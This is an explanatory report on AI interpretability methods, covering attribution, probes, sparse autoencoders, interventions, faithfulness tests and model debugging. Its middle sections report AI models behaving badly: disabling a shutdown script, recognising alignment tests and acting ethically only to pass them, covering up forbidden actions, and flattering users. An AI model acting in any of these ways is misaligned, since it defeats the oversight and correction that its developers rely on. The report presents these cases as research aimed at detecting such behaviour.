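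Another objection is that an explanation of what caused an output may not give people a reason they can judge. *Against Interpretability* (Pedeferri, 2021) summarises a paper of the same name by Maya Krishnan, who denies that interpretability should be a requirement for AI at all. Krishnan argues that the term is unclear, since it could refer to understanding a prediction, the process that produced it, or the justification for it. Someone can understand one of these without understanding the others. If a person explains an answer by describing how their neurons fired, they have given a cause but not a reason, and a trace of activity through a neural network may be no more helpful. Krishnan adds that people want interpretability for the sake of other goals, such as fairness, and there may be other ways to reach them.

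The pneumonia case partly answers Krishnan's objection. The asthma rule only described what moved the prediction, but doctors could judge it because they understood asthma. Explanations of large networks often refer to things people don't understand. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) note in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that a radiologist needs to know whether a diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features, and that a developer can do little with the finding that layers 7 and 9 of a network interact. Krishnan's objection therefore holds against methods that describe only the network's own parts, but it has much less force when someone can translate those parts into familiar concepts.

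Doshi-Velez and Kim would accept that interpretability is a means to other ends, since they recommend it as a way to check for fairness, privacy and reliability. Krishnan doesn't claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning the concept. Pedeferri agrees that it needs a clearer definition but wants to keep it, partly because people have a right to know how a system assessed them.

### What people do with explanations

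Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted researchers to test explanations on people, ideally on real users doing their usual work. For example, researchers could have doctors make diagnoses using the model's explanations, then compare the results with diagnoses made using explanations written by people. It is cheaper to give lay people a simplified task, such as predicting what the model will output for a new input, or saying what would have to change for the output to be different. Researchers can also score an explanation without testing it on people, using a formal measure such as how few inputs it mentions, but that only makes sense if earlier experiments have shown that people do better with explanations that score well.

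*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reports a series of experiments with 3,800 participants. In one, people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Each participant saw a version of the model with either two inputs or eight, and with its weights either shown or hidden. All versions made the same predictions. People who saw the weights of the two-input version were better at predicting its output, as expected, but they didn't follow its advice more closely. People who saw the weights were also worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, probably because of information overload.

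In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) chose tasks on which people and an AI were about equally accurate, so that each could correct the other. Participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, and answered questions from the American law-school admission test. People and the AI together did better than either alone, but explanations of the AI's answers did not improve accuracy further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

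This result counts against using explanations as a safeguard, because a safeguard has to make people more sceptical of wrong answers in particular. Shen describes a similar result from older research on automation, in which people who learned why a system had made a mistake trusted it more, even when that trust was unwarranted. Orgad and colleagues cite a more recent paper, by Spillner and colleagues in 2025, as evidence that explanations do not reliably improve people's performance.

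The participants in the two 2021 studies were mostly lay people making a series of quick decisions. An auditor with weeks to search one model for faults is in a different position. So were the doctors who read the pneumonia rules, who had to judge a general pattern once, using knowledge the model lacked. I think it is a mistake to infer from the apartment study that experts can't use explanations. But people who design loan or medical software often plan to show an explanation beside each decision, and the evidence for that use is discouraging.

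### Comparison with cheaper methods

Even an explanation that improves judgement may not be worth producing if a method that takes less work leads to the same decision. Orgad and colleagues propose to judge interpretability research by whether it is actionable, meaning that its findings guide decisions people would not otherwise have made, for a purpose outside interpretability. They grade it on how precisely it specifies the action and on how well anyone has tested whether the action helps. A remark that the findings "could inform safety research" ranks lowest on precision.

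They also argue that researchers should compare interpretability methods with ordinary tools as well as with each other. These tools include prompting (giving the model written instructions) and fine-tuning (training it further on chosen examples). A useful intervention should also work on other models and leave unrelated behaviour unchanged. Even at a 2025 workshop devoted to actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submitted papers had at least one reviewer who found them insufficiently actionable.

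AxBench, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues published in 2025, makes such a comparison for steering, which means altering a language model's activations as it runs to change its output. To make a chatbot talk about bridges, for instance, an engineer can add the pattern of activations that stands for bridges or ask for this in the prompt. Orgad and colleagues report that prompting and fine-tuning often did better than the interpretability methods.

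Google DeepMind's interpretability team had similar disappointments with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features, each ideally standing for a recognisable concept. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) say in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team spent much of 2024 on them. The team expected classifiers built from a few readable features to hold up better on unfamiliar kinds of data, but they mostly didn't. The autoencoders also did poorly at unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model. The team had measured progress by how accurately the autoencoders reproduced the original activations with a given number of features, and it now says it couldn't tell how much an improvement on that measure mattered.

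The autoencoders did better at finding things nobody had set out to find. They helped to extract a hidden goal from a model, and to show that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing. Nanda and colleagues conclude that autoencoders are powerful for discovery, but that researchers who already know what to look for should build a dataset for it. The autoencoders' weaker results on other tasks therefore only partly undermine the argument from incompleteness, which is about faults that nobody has thought to specify.

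Sometimes reading a model's output is enough to explain its behaviour. The same team studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. It did this even when told to allow the shutdown, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, without examining its activations, and found that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied.

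In another case, the outputs were misleading. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. According to Nanda and colleagues, the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic's researchers subtracted a pattern linked to this recognition from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. Subtracting the pattern can also disturb other behaviour, so the 8% may not be exact, but the increase showed that the 0% was unreliable. Even here, sparse autoencoders did no better than simple steering.

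### The laboratories' change of priorities

These experiences changed what the largest laboratories work on. In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues announced that the DeepMind team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. Instead, the team would choose practical problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, pick a measurable task to stand in for each one, and try the simplest methods first. They warn that these stand-in tasks can mislead. For example, a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions ("I should lie now") would do very well on a benchmark but miss real strategic deception.

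An obvious objection is that important discoveries often come from curiosity and cannot be predicted. The DeepMind researchers think this might be true, and they disagree among themselves about how much curiosity-driven research to do. But they think the field already does too much of it, because researchers enjoy it. Orgad and colleagues also see a place for exploratory research, and say only that the field would have more impact if it tracked what its findings make possible.

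Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Its main aim had been to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable parts. It now concentrates on work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on new ways to describe what models do at different levels of abstraction. Part of the reason is that reading a model's written reasoning, which is the easier alternative, may be becoming less useful. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, an investigation like the one into Gemini's shutdown behaviour will be harder to do by reading alone.

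Lindsey also mentions a growing need to investigate incidents in which models attacked real systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. These investigations often depend on finding out what the model was computing when it acted.

Some evidence suggests that newer tools can beat the alternatives. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), most of them at Anthropic, trained one copy of a language model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. A description scores well if the reconstruction is close. They then gave the tool to AI agents tasked with finding what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. These agents did better than agents with the baseline methods, and could succeed without seeing the model's training data. The training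 doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, so the researchers checked their findings by other means. Planted faults may also be easier to find than those that arise by accident. Still, this is the kind of comparison that Orgad and colleagues ask for.

Some researchers still hope to read whole networks. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire proposes in an informal essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, that researchers misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. In InceptionV1, an older image model, almost none of the neurons in the last layer made sense to people. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data, 99–100% of them were easy to interpret. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. Even if it is right, knowing what each neuron responds to would not be enough to know what a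 network will do.

### Models simple enough to read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin draws a different conclusion from the trouble with explanations. She argues that people should use models they can read instead of explaining black boxes. In a passage that Shen quotes, Rudin writes that "explanations must be wrong", because an explanation that matched the model perfectly would be the model. Anyone who relies on an explanation therefore has to trust both the model and the explanation. People who can read the model directly don't have to ask whether an explanation is faithful to it.

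Rudin's best-known example predicts whether someone will be arrested again within two years. It predicts a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts none for everyone else. This is about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary model that American courts have used for the same purpose. The short scoring formulas that Singh and Castillo studied in Catalonia are the same kind of model, as is the loan model.

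Whether a person can read a model depends on more than its type. Lipton distinguishes three senses in which a model can be transparent: a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time, each input and weight has an intuitive meaning, or people understand the training procedure. The loan model is transparent in the first two senses. A linear model with thousands of inputs fails the first, and a compact neural network might be easier to follow. Weights can also mislead. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

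The approach works best where there are a few meaningful inputs and a simple model is about as accurate as a complicated one. Credit scoring often meets both conditions. FICO, whose credit scores are widely used in the US, has said that it trains its models with logistic regression, a method close to the loan formula, partly because the results are interpretable. Shen objects that in many other important applications transparent models haven't matched the best black boxes, and that a black box which fulfils the contract better deserves more trust. The second point is right if the contract is complete. But accuracy alone was not a complete contract in the pneumonia project, where choosing the neural network because it was the most accurate model could have killed people.

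People can still miss a readable model's mistakes, as the apartment experiments showed. And for images, speech and open-ended text, nobody has found a formula or a short list of rules that performs nearly as well as a large network. A lender can replace a black-box credit model with one that has three weights, but a company that wants a chatbot has to find a way to examine the network it has.

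## What interpretability methods measure and how far to trust them

Researchers have four main ways to examine a network that is too large to read. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the field as a spectrum from correlation to cause. Some methods show only that something inside the network correlates with a behaviour, while others show that it helps cause it. People who rely on an explanation need to know which kind of evidence their method provides, because a network can contain information that has no effect on its output.

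| Method | What the researcher does | Access needed | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Divides one output into shares credited to each input | Inputs and outputs, though some versions need the weights | Which inputs moved the output, but not how the network used them |
| Probe | Trains a small classifier to read a property from the activations | Activations, and examples with known answers | A correlation between the activations and the property |
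| Sparse autoencoder | Trains a second network to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features | Activations for a very large number of inputs | A correlation between a feature and the inputs that activate it |
| Intervention | Changes the activations during a run and compares the outputs | The ability to read and change activations | A causal effect of that change on the output |

### Attribution

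The best-known way to divide an output among inputs is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a group's earnings among its members. If the members join one at a time, each arrival changes the group's earnings by an amount that may depend on who has already joined. A member's Shapley value is the average change their arrival makes over every possible order of joining.

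In a model, the inputs take the place of the members. Let v(S) be the model's average output when the inputs in a set S have the applicant's values and the other inputs vary as they do among all applicants. Then:

share of input i = sum over all sets S without i of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of inputs and |S| is the number of those in S. The factor with the factorials is the fraction of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. The shares always add up to the difference between the applicant's output and the average output.

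The applicant whom the loan model refused had a score of 13, an income of $40,000, one year at the address and one missed payment. Before we know anything about this person, our best estimate of the score is the average, 27. Learning the income lowers the estimate to 23, and then learning the years at the address lowers it to 13. Learning about the missed payment changes nothing, because the average applicant has one too. The shares are therefore −4 for income, −10 for years at the address and 0 for missed payments.

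If the inputs are independent, any other order gives the same three numbers, because the loan model only adds up weighted inputs. Each input's share is then its weight times its difference from the average: 4 × (4 − 5) = −4, 2 × (1 − 6) = −10 and −5 × (1 − 1) = 0.

The order does matter when inputs interact. Suppose the lender wants to explain the decision instead of the score, counts an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0, and fills in unknown inputs with the average applicant's values. Another applicant has an income of $30,000, two years at the address and one missed payment. With this applicant's income and the average number of years, the score is 19, which means a refusal. It is also 19 with this applicant's years and the average income. Whichever of the two inputs comes first changes the decision from 1 to 0, and the other then changes nothing, so each gets a share of −½. Raising only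 one of them to the average would still leave the applicant refused, so the shares don't replace a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would have led to approval.

Correlated inputs cause a different difficulty, because learning one input changes the expected values of the others. Suppose applicants who earn $40,000 have lived at their address for four years on average, and applicants with one year at their address earn $45,000 on average. Learning that the first applicant earns $40,000 now lowers the expected score to 19, because it also lowers the expected number of years. Learning the years first lowers it to 15. Averaging over both orders gives −5 for income and −9 for years.

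An analyst can also vary the unknown inputs independently, even though they are correlated in reality, which gives −4 and −10 again. These shares describe how the model responds to changes in its inputs, whereas −5 and −9 partly reflect how the inputs are correlated among the applicants. But with this method the model must score combinations of inputs that hardly ever occur, and its behaviour on those may be irrelevant.

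An exact calculation needs a value for every subset of the inputs. There are eight subsets for three inputs, but more than a billion for 30. SHAP, a widely used tool that Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, therefore estimates the shares. For images, researchers often use saliency maps. Many of these colour each pixel by its gradient, which is how fast the output changes when that pixel changes slightly. Calculating gradients requires access to the model's weights.

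The gradients of the loan model's score are 4, 2 and −5 for every applicant. One more missed payment therefore changes the score more than one more year at the address or another $10,000 of income, although missed payments had a Shapley share of zero. Both results are correct, because the gradient measures the effect of a small change from the applicant's current position, while the Shapley value measures the effect of the applicant's difference from the average. An auditor who takes the Shapley share of zero to mean that the model ignores missed payments has misunderstood the method. Barez and colleagues note that attribution methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction, and recommend them for debugging and initial audits, not for explaining internal computation.

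### Probes

To train a probe, researchers run the network on examples for which they know the answer, such as sentences marked as positive or negative, and record the activations at one layer. They then fit a small classifier, often a logistic regression:

probability of the property = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·a + b))

Here a is the list of activations, w is a list with one weight for each activation, and w·a is the weighted sum of the activations. The number b shifts that sum up or down. Training the probe changes only w and b, not the network. If the probe predicts the property well on new examples, the activations contain information about the property.

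A probe can read information from a network even if the network doesn't use it. Suppose the lender's developers add a unit to the loan model that records whether someone applied by phone, but training gives this unit a weight of zero. A probe could read the information perfectly, yet changing the unit's value would never change anyone's score. A real network can carry such information for many layers because nothing in training removed it.

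Researchers keep probes small because a large classifier could itself compute the property. For example, if a network's activations encode the text of a sum, a large enough probe could learn to add, and its success would be little evidence that the network had added. But a small probe can fail when the information is present in a form too complicated for it to decode, so a failed probe is weak evidence that a network lacks some information.

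For some purposes a correlation is enough. A company that wants an alarm for deceptive answers may not care whether the activations behind the alarm cause the deception, as long as the alarm is accurate. But the correlation may break when the inputs change. Barez and colleagues say that researchers need interventions to check whether a probe that detects deception has raised a false alarm, and further analysis to find out why the model was deceptive.

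### Sparse autoencoders

Unlike probes, which find only properties that somebody has thought to label, sparse autoencoders need no labels. Researchers developed them for language models largely because single neurons, the units of a network, often seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a network has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it stores them as overlapping directions that each involve many neurons.

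The autoencoder turns a list of N activations, a, into a longer list of M feature strengths, f, and then tries to rebuild the original:

f = ReLU(W × a + b)

rebuilt a = D × f + c

loss = (distance between a and rebuilt a)² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_M)

Training chooses the numbers in W, b, D and c. Each column of D is a direction, called a feature. The last term penalises using many features, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Designers usually fix the length of each direction, since otherwise training could reduce the penalty just by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

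Suppose a layer has two activations, 3 and 4 for some text. The autoencoder could rebuild them as 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), with a penalty of 7λ, or as 5 × (0.6, 0.8), with a penalty of 5λ. Both reconstructions are exact, so training favours the single direction (0.6, 0.8) because its penalty is smaller. Researchers then read the texts in which this feature is strongest. If they are all about Paris, the researchers label it "Paris". The label is a hypothesis that the feature's activation correlates with that topic, and it may not fit texts in which the feature is only weakly active.

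The rebuilt activations also leave things out. In a comment in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024), Bushnaq estimated how much inserting the best autoencoders of the time at a single layer worsened a language model's predictions. The predictions usually became as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Papers tended to obscure this by reporting the rise in loss on a linear scale. An increase from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because reducing a model's loss takes more computing power when the loss is already low. Researchers have since changed the designs, but the comparison explains why readable features may still describe the whole network poorly.

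The features also depend on the texts used to train the autoencoder. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature that researchers found in chat conversations and linked to a model's refusal of harmful requests. The feature did not carry over when the same model processed ordinary web text. An auditor who knows which features are active in a test conversation therefore can't assume that they mean the same thing elsewhere.

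### Interventions

Researchers can find out whether a network uses something by changing it. They run the network, alter the activations at a chosen point, let the remaining layers continue, and measure the difference:

effect = output after the change − output without it

In ablation, researchers remove a neuron or feature. To remove a feature whose direction is the unit vector v, they replace the activations a with a − (a·v)v. In steering, they add the feature instead, using a + αv, where α sets the strength. In activation patching, they copy activations from a run on a different input. For example, they run a language model on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and on "The Colosseum is in the city of", then copy one layer's activations from the second run into the first. If the model now predicts "Rome", the copied activations carry information about the city that later layers use.

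We can run the same experiment on the loan model. The refused applicant's three products are 16, 2 and −5, which add up to a score of 13. If we replace the 2 with the average applicant's second product, 12, the score rises to 23 and the model approves the loan. If we change the unit that records phone applications, the score stays at 13. The probe could read both the second product and the phone unit, but only the intervention shows that the score depends on the product and not on the phone unit.

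The size of an effect depends on the replacement value. Setting the applicant's income product to zero lowers the score by 16 points, from 13 to −3, while replacing it with the average value of 20 raises the score by 4. "The effect of income" therefore has no meaning until the researcher specifies the comparison value. Zero is an odd choice here because hardly any loan applicants have no income.

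Interventions can also miss a cause when another part of the network can do the same job. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the example of a tiny network that receives one bit, X, and copies it to two internal units, A and B. The network outputs 1 if either unit is 1. If a researcher sets just one of the units to zero, the other still produces the right output. Someone who ablates one unit at a time would therefore conclude that neither matters, although ablating both destroys the behaviour. Real networks have similar redundancy, and researchers use the term "hydra effect" for cases where other parts of a network compensate for a removed one.

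Searching this network instead for the smallest part sufficient to produce the output gives two answers, A alone and B alone, with no reason to prefer either. But if the input is 0 and the researcher sets A to 1, the output becomes 1, which couldn't happen if the output depended only on B. The same experiment on B shows that the output depends on both units.

Steering with a large α can push activations to values that never occur in ordinary use, so a change in the output may show what a network can be made to do rather than what it normally does. Lee and colleagues report that steering also has widely varying effects across inputs and sometimes changes unrelated behaviour. A feature that detects something may not control the network's response to it, and this difference matters for planted triggers.

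When researchers map a circuit, a set of connected parts that together produce a behaviour, they usually explain how the model chooses a single token. Barez and colleagues point out that behaviour that unfolds over many tokens, such as a plan or a long argument, remains difficult to explain this way. Even a correct account of a mechanism doesn't guarantee that engineers can control it, partly because of the hydra effect, in which other parts of the model compensate when one part is disabled.

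### Tests of faithfulness

An explanation can look sensible and still be unfaithful, so researchers need tests that could expose a bad one. In an early test, in 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers and recomputed the saliency maps. Some methods still produced plausible maps, which couldn't have shown what the network had learned because the random weights contained nothing learned. A map that mainly traces the outlines of objects, for instance, would look reasonable for almost any network.

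*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes similar findings for probes, sparse autoencoders and circuits. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity appeared to predict the emotional content of the pictures, because the neuroscientists had not corrected for the number of places tested. A scanner measures thousands of places, and if each of 10,000 has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 500 will give one.

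A correction for the number of comparisons is not always enough for neural networks, because random networks still preserve a lot of information about their inputs. The paper therefore recommends running the same interpretability method on many networks of the same design with random weights. If T is the method's score on the trained network and B is the number of random networks, then:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least T) / (B + 1)

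If 3 of 100 random networks do as well as the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. A low p means that the network's design alone would rarely produce a result this good. Twenty random networks are enough to get p below the usual threshold of 0.05 if none of them does as well as the trained one.

The researchers tried this test on BERT, with probes that predicted whether film reviews were positive. The probes did much better than guessing on every layer of the trained model, but the test couldn't distinguish them from probes on 100 random versions of BERT on any layer. Both the trained and random models contain information about sentiment, because words such as "terrible" are in the input and enough of that information survives random layers for a probe to find it. The probes' accuracy therefore doesn't show that the trained layers computed the sentiment.

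Two other experiments gave more encouraging results. Probes for parts of speech beat the random baseline in BERT's middle layers, though by much less than they beat guessing. Probes also predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small language model. They explained about 45% of the variation in location using only the model's first representation of the place names, before the main layers had processed them. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while trained layers raised it slightly, and by the last layers the gap between the two was far too large to be chance. So the network learned something about geography, but much less than one would infer from the raw score alone.

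Passing this test is only weak evidence for an explanation, since several incompatible explanations may all beat the random networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating an explanation as a simplified model that has to predict the results of a stated set of experiments on the network. The explanation's error is the average gap between the predicted and actual results. If several explanations tie for the lowest error, researchers should report all of them, along with how much their findings vary between datasets and random seeds. For the network with two redundant units, researchers would report that either unit might be sufficient until an experiment that sets the units separately narrows the choice.

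Finding the right experiments is difficult in a network with billions of weights, where nobody knows beforehand which parts are redundant. The proposal makes that uncertainty visible but doesn't remove it. It also isn't meant for exploratory work, where researchers are still looking for hypotheses to test.

Lee and colleagues apply a similar standard to individual claims. They argue that an interpretability finding should be falsifiable, meaning an experiment could prove it wrong. It should also be reproducible and predict what the model will do in new conditions. Otherwise a researcher can reinterpret any result to fit the claim.

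The main example is a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and has to choose a gender for the doctor. Suppose one neuron determines whether the model chooses the masculine form, and that in the training data all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. The descriptions "this neuron detects doctors" and "this neuron detects men" then fit the data equally well. The first would suggest that the model infers gender from profession, which might be an unwanted bias, while the second would only describe ordinary grammar.

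The two claims lead to different predictions about a female doctor and a male nurse. A researcher who says the neuron detects doctors should predict that it will respond to the female doctor and not to the male nurse, then test both. An intervention on the original sentence couldn't settle the question, because it would confirm only that the neuron affects the gender of the translation.

Lee and colleagues rate four methods on whether they are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and judge that none fully meets all three standards. They consider probing reproducible but only possibly falsifiable and predictive. They rate sparse autoencoders as not reproducible, and judge that attention maps, which show how strongly a language model connects each word with the others, meet none of the standards. They consider concept bottleneck models, which must reason through concepts that experts chose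 in advance, falsifiable but not predictive. These ratings are judgements, and I think they are most useful as questions to ask about a particular finding, since a carefully tested claim about one feature can be better evidence than a poorly tested probe.

### The dispute over readable neurons

People could avoid much of the trouble with sparse autoencoders if they could interpret the original neurons, but early evidence suggested that they couldn't. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

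Cammarata now gives a very different estimate for Qwen3-32B, a more recent language model. The estimate treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". Roughly 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In this view, neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things often began by detecting one idea and extended to related ones. For example, a neuron that first detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters.

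The percentages depend on what counts as a single function. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so it looks more specialized if researchers ignore weak activations. Cammarata says the estimates come from preliminary audits and are a broad indication, not a precise score.

The essay attracted a lot of attention and quick objections. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay was little more than a hunch and didn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, put the share of a leading model's computation that researchers can explain at below 0.01%, and wrote that the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly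 changed the overall outlook. He also thinks it stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026). Cammarata accepts that some readers took the claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

Hilton's figure is about how the whole network works and Cammarata's is only about what each neuron responds to, so both can be roughly right. Potts's complaint about evidence was stronger in October than it is now, because Cammarata's colleagues have since published experiments.

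In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many blocks of neurons. For every token, they ablated the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the blocks it passed through, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote descriptions of individual neurons, and another model used these to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This comparison is fairly easy, because even a vague description such as "places in America" would rule out most random passages.

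A harder test was to ablate a neuron and replace its strong activations with ones simulated from its description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than any text in a 10-billion-token collection did. These experiments give better evidence for the descriptions than plausibility alone, although the descriptions work best for strong activations. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

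In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap of Anthropic argue that earlier researchers paid too much attention to what makes a neuron fire and too little to what it contributes. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John". Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off and by moving the neurons' outputs to other layers, so the evidence is partly causal.

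Even readable neurons may be too numerous to follow. The pseudonymous *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep the loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. If 3% of the neurons needed in the largest model were not understood, in line with Cammarata's estimate for Qwen3-32B, every token would involve more than 8,000 unexplained neurons. The study also found that the model Tigges and colleagues studied needs about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%, when the count includes a block that processes every token.

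inneratom-ai did not test whether people can understand the individual neurons, and plans a separate labelling study for that. For practical work, the advantage of neurons so far is mostly convenience. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons chosen without any extra training could steer models about as well as trained methods. They detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

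## Debuggability and the repair of faults

A system is debuggable if the people who maintain it can notice a fault, find its cause, repair it and confirm that the repair broke nothing else. Interpretability could help with each of these steps, because an engineer who knows why a model misbehaves may know where to change it.

### Four steps, for programs and for models

Suppose the lender's website shows the wrong monthly repayment on 15-year loans, and a customer complains. A programmer enters the same loan, sees the same wrong figure, and follows the calculation to a line that divides by 120 months instead of 180. The programmer corrects that line, adds a test for a 15-year loan and reruns the old tests. Any part of the program that doesn't use the line behaves as it did before.

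Even the first step is harder with the loan model. If it refuses someone who would have repaid, that isn't necessarily a fault, because a model with 90% accuracy gets one case in ten wrong. Some faults produce no wrong answers in testing. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) calls these "right for the wrong reasons" bugs and notes that neither the predictions nor the usual test metrics reveal them. The skin-lesion classifier that relied on surgical ink had such a bug.

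The cause of a fault can also lie in more places. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) sorts faults by where they enter: the training data (for example, wrong labels), the model (code that accidentally resets some weights), or the inputs during use (images unlike those in the training data). The training objective can be at fault too. For example, a chatbot rewarded in training for pleasing its users may learn to flatter them.

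Sometimes the fault is in the scaffold, the software that assembles an agent's prompts, rather than in the model. Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, studied language models acting as agents that carry out tasks for a user. Three of the models repeated a question that the user had already answered, at rates of 45% to 67%. The researchers first treated this as a fault in the weights, but it disappeared when they changed the scaffold so that the agent could see its own previous question.

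Repairing a model and checking the repair are difficult because the model's parts depend on each other. Sculley and colleagues at Google summarized this as "changing anything changes everything" in a 2015 paper on technical debt, the future cost of engineering shortcuts. If engineers add or drop an input, or change how they select the data, training may adjust all the other weights in response.

The loan model shows this on a small scale. Suppose the lender decides that the model penalizes recent moves too heavily, and lowers the weight on years at the address from 2 to 1. To keep the average applicant seven points above the cut-off, it also lowers the cut-off from 20 to 14. An applicant with an income of $40,000, one year at the address and no missed payments used to score 18 and be refused, but now scores 17 and is approved. Someone with an income of $20,000, ten years at the address and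 one missed payment used to score 23 and be approved, but now scores 13 and is refused. The lender can work out who loses from the repair because the model has only three weights, but in a model with billions it could only test for side effects that somebody thinks of.

### Noticing a fault that nobody has named

Explanations should be most useful for finding faults that don't show in the output. Adebayo and colleagues ran two studies of whether people can use explanations to find such faults.

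In the 2020 study, 54 people acted as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs, the model's predictions and saliency maps made by one of three methods, then rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The median ratings for a sound model were 4, 4 and 3 for the three methods. For a model that had learned to rely on the background, they were 2, 2 and 3. Most participants said the maps for this model didn't highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended it.

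They rejected a model trained on partly wrong labels more firmly, with medians of 1, 2 and 1. Adebayo and colleagues found that this was mainly because its predictions were visibly wrong. The maps could hardly have helped, because a model trained with the right label for an image and a model trained with the wrong one produced similar maps of it, scoring 0.73 to 0.99 on a scale where 1 means identical. Most people know something about dogs, so the participants could probably judge the predictions for themselves. People who couldn't might have paid the maps more attention.

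The second study tested directly whether people need to know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They told one group about the false cues that a dog classifier might be using, and told the other group nothing. Participants saw one of three explanations or none. SmoothGrad is a saliency map averaged over slightly noisy copies of the image. TCAV measures how much a concept that the user supplies, such as stripes, affects the output. The third explanation was a ranking of the training images that had most influence on the prediction. The median ratings, on the same scale from 1 to 5, were:

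| Explanation | Sound model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had TCAV and knew about the possible cues rejected the faulty model. Among those who didn't know about the cues, each explanation lowered the faulty model's median rating from 4 to 3. The drop was statistically significant, but a rating of 3 still means undecided, and the influential images lowered the sound model's rating just as much.

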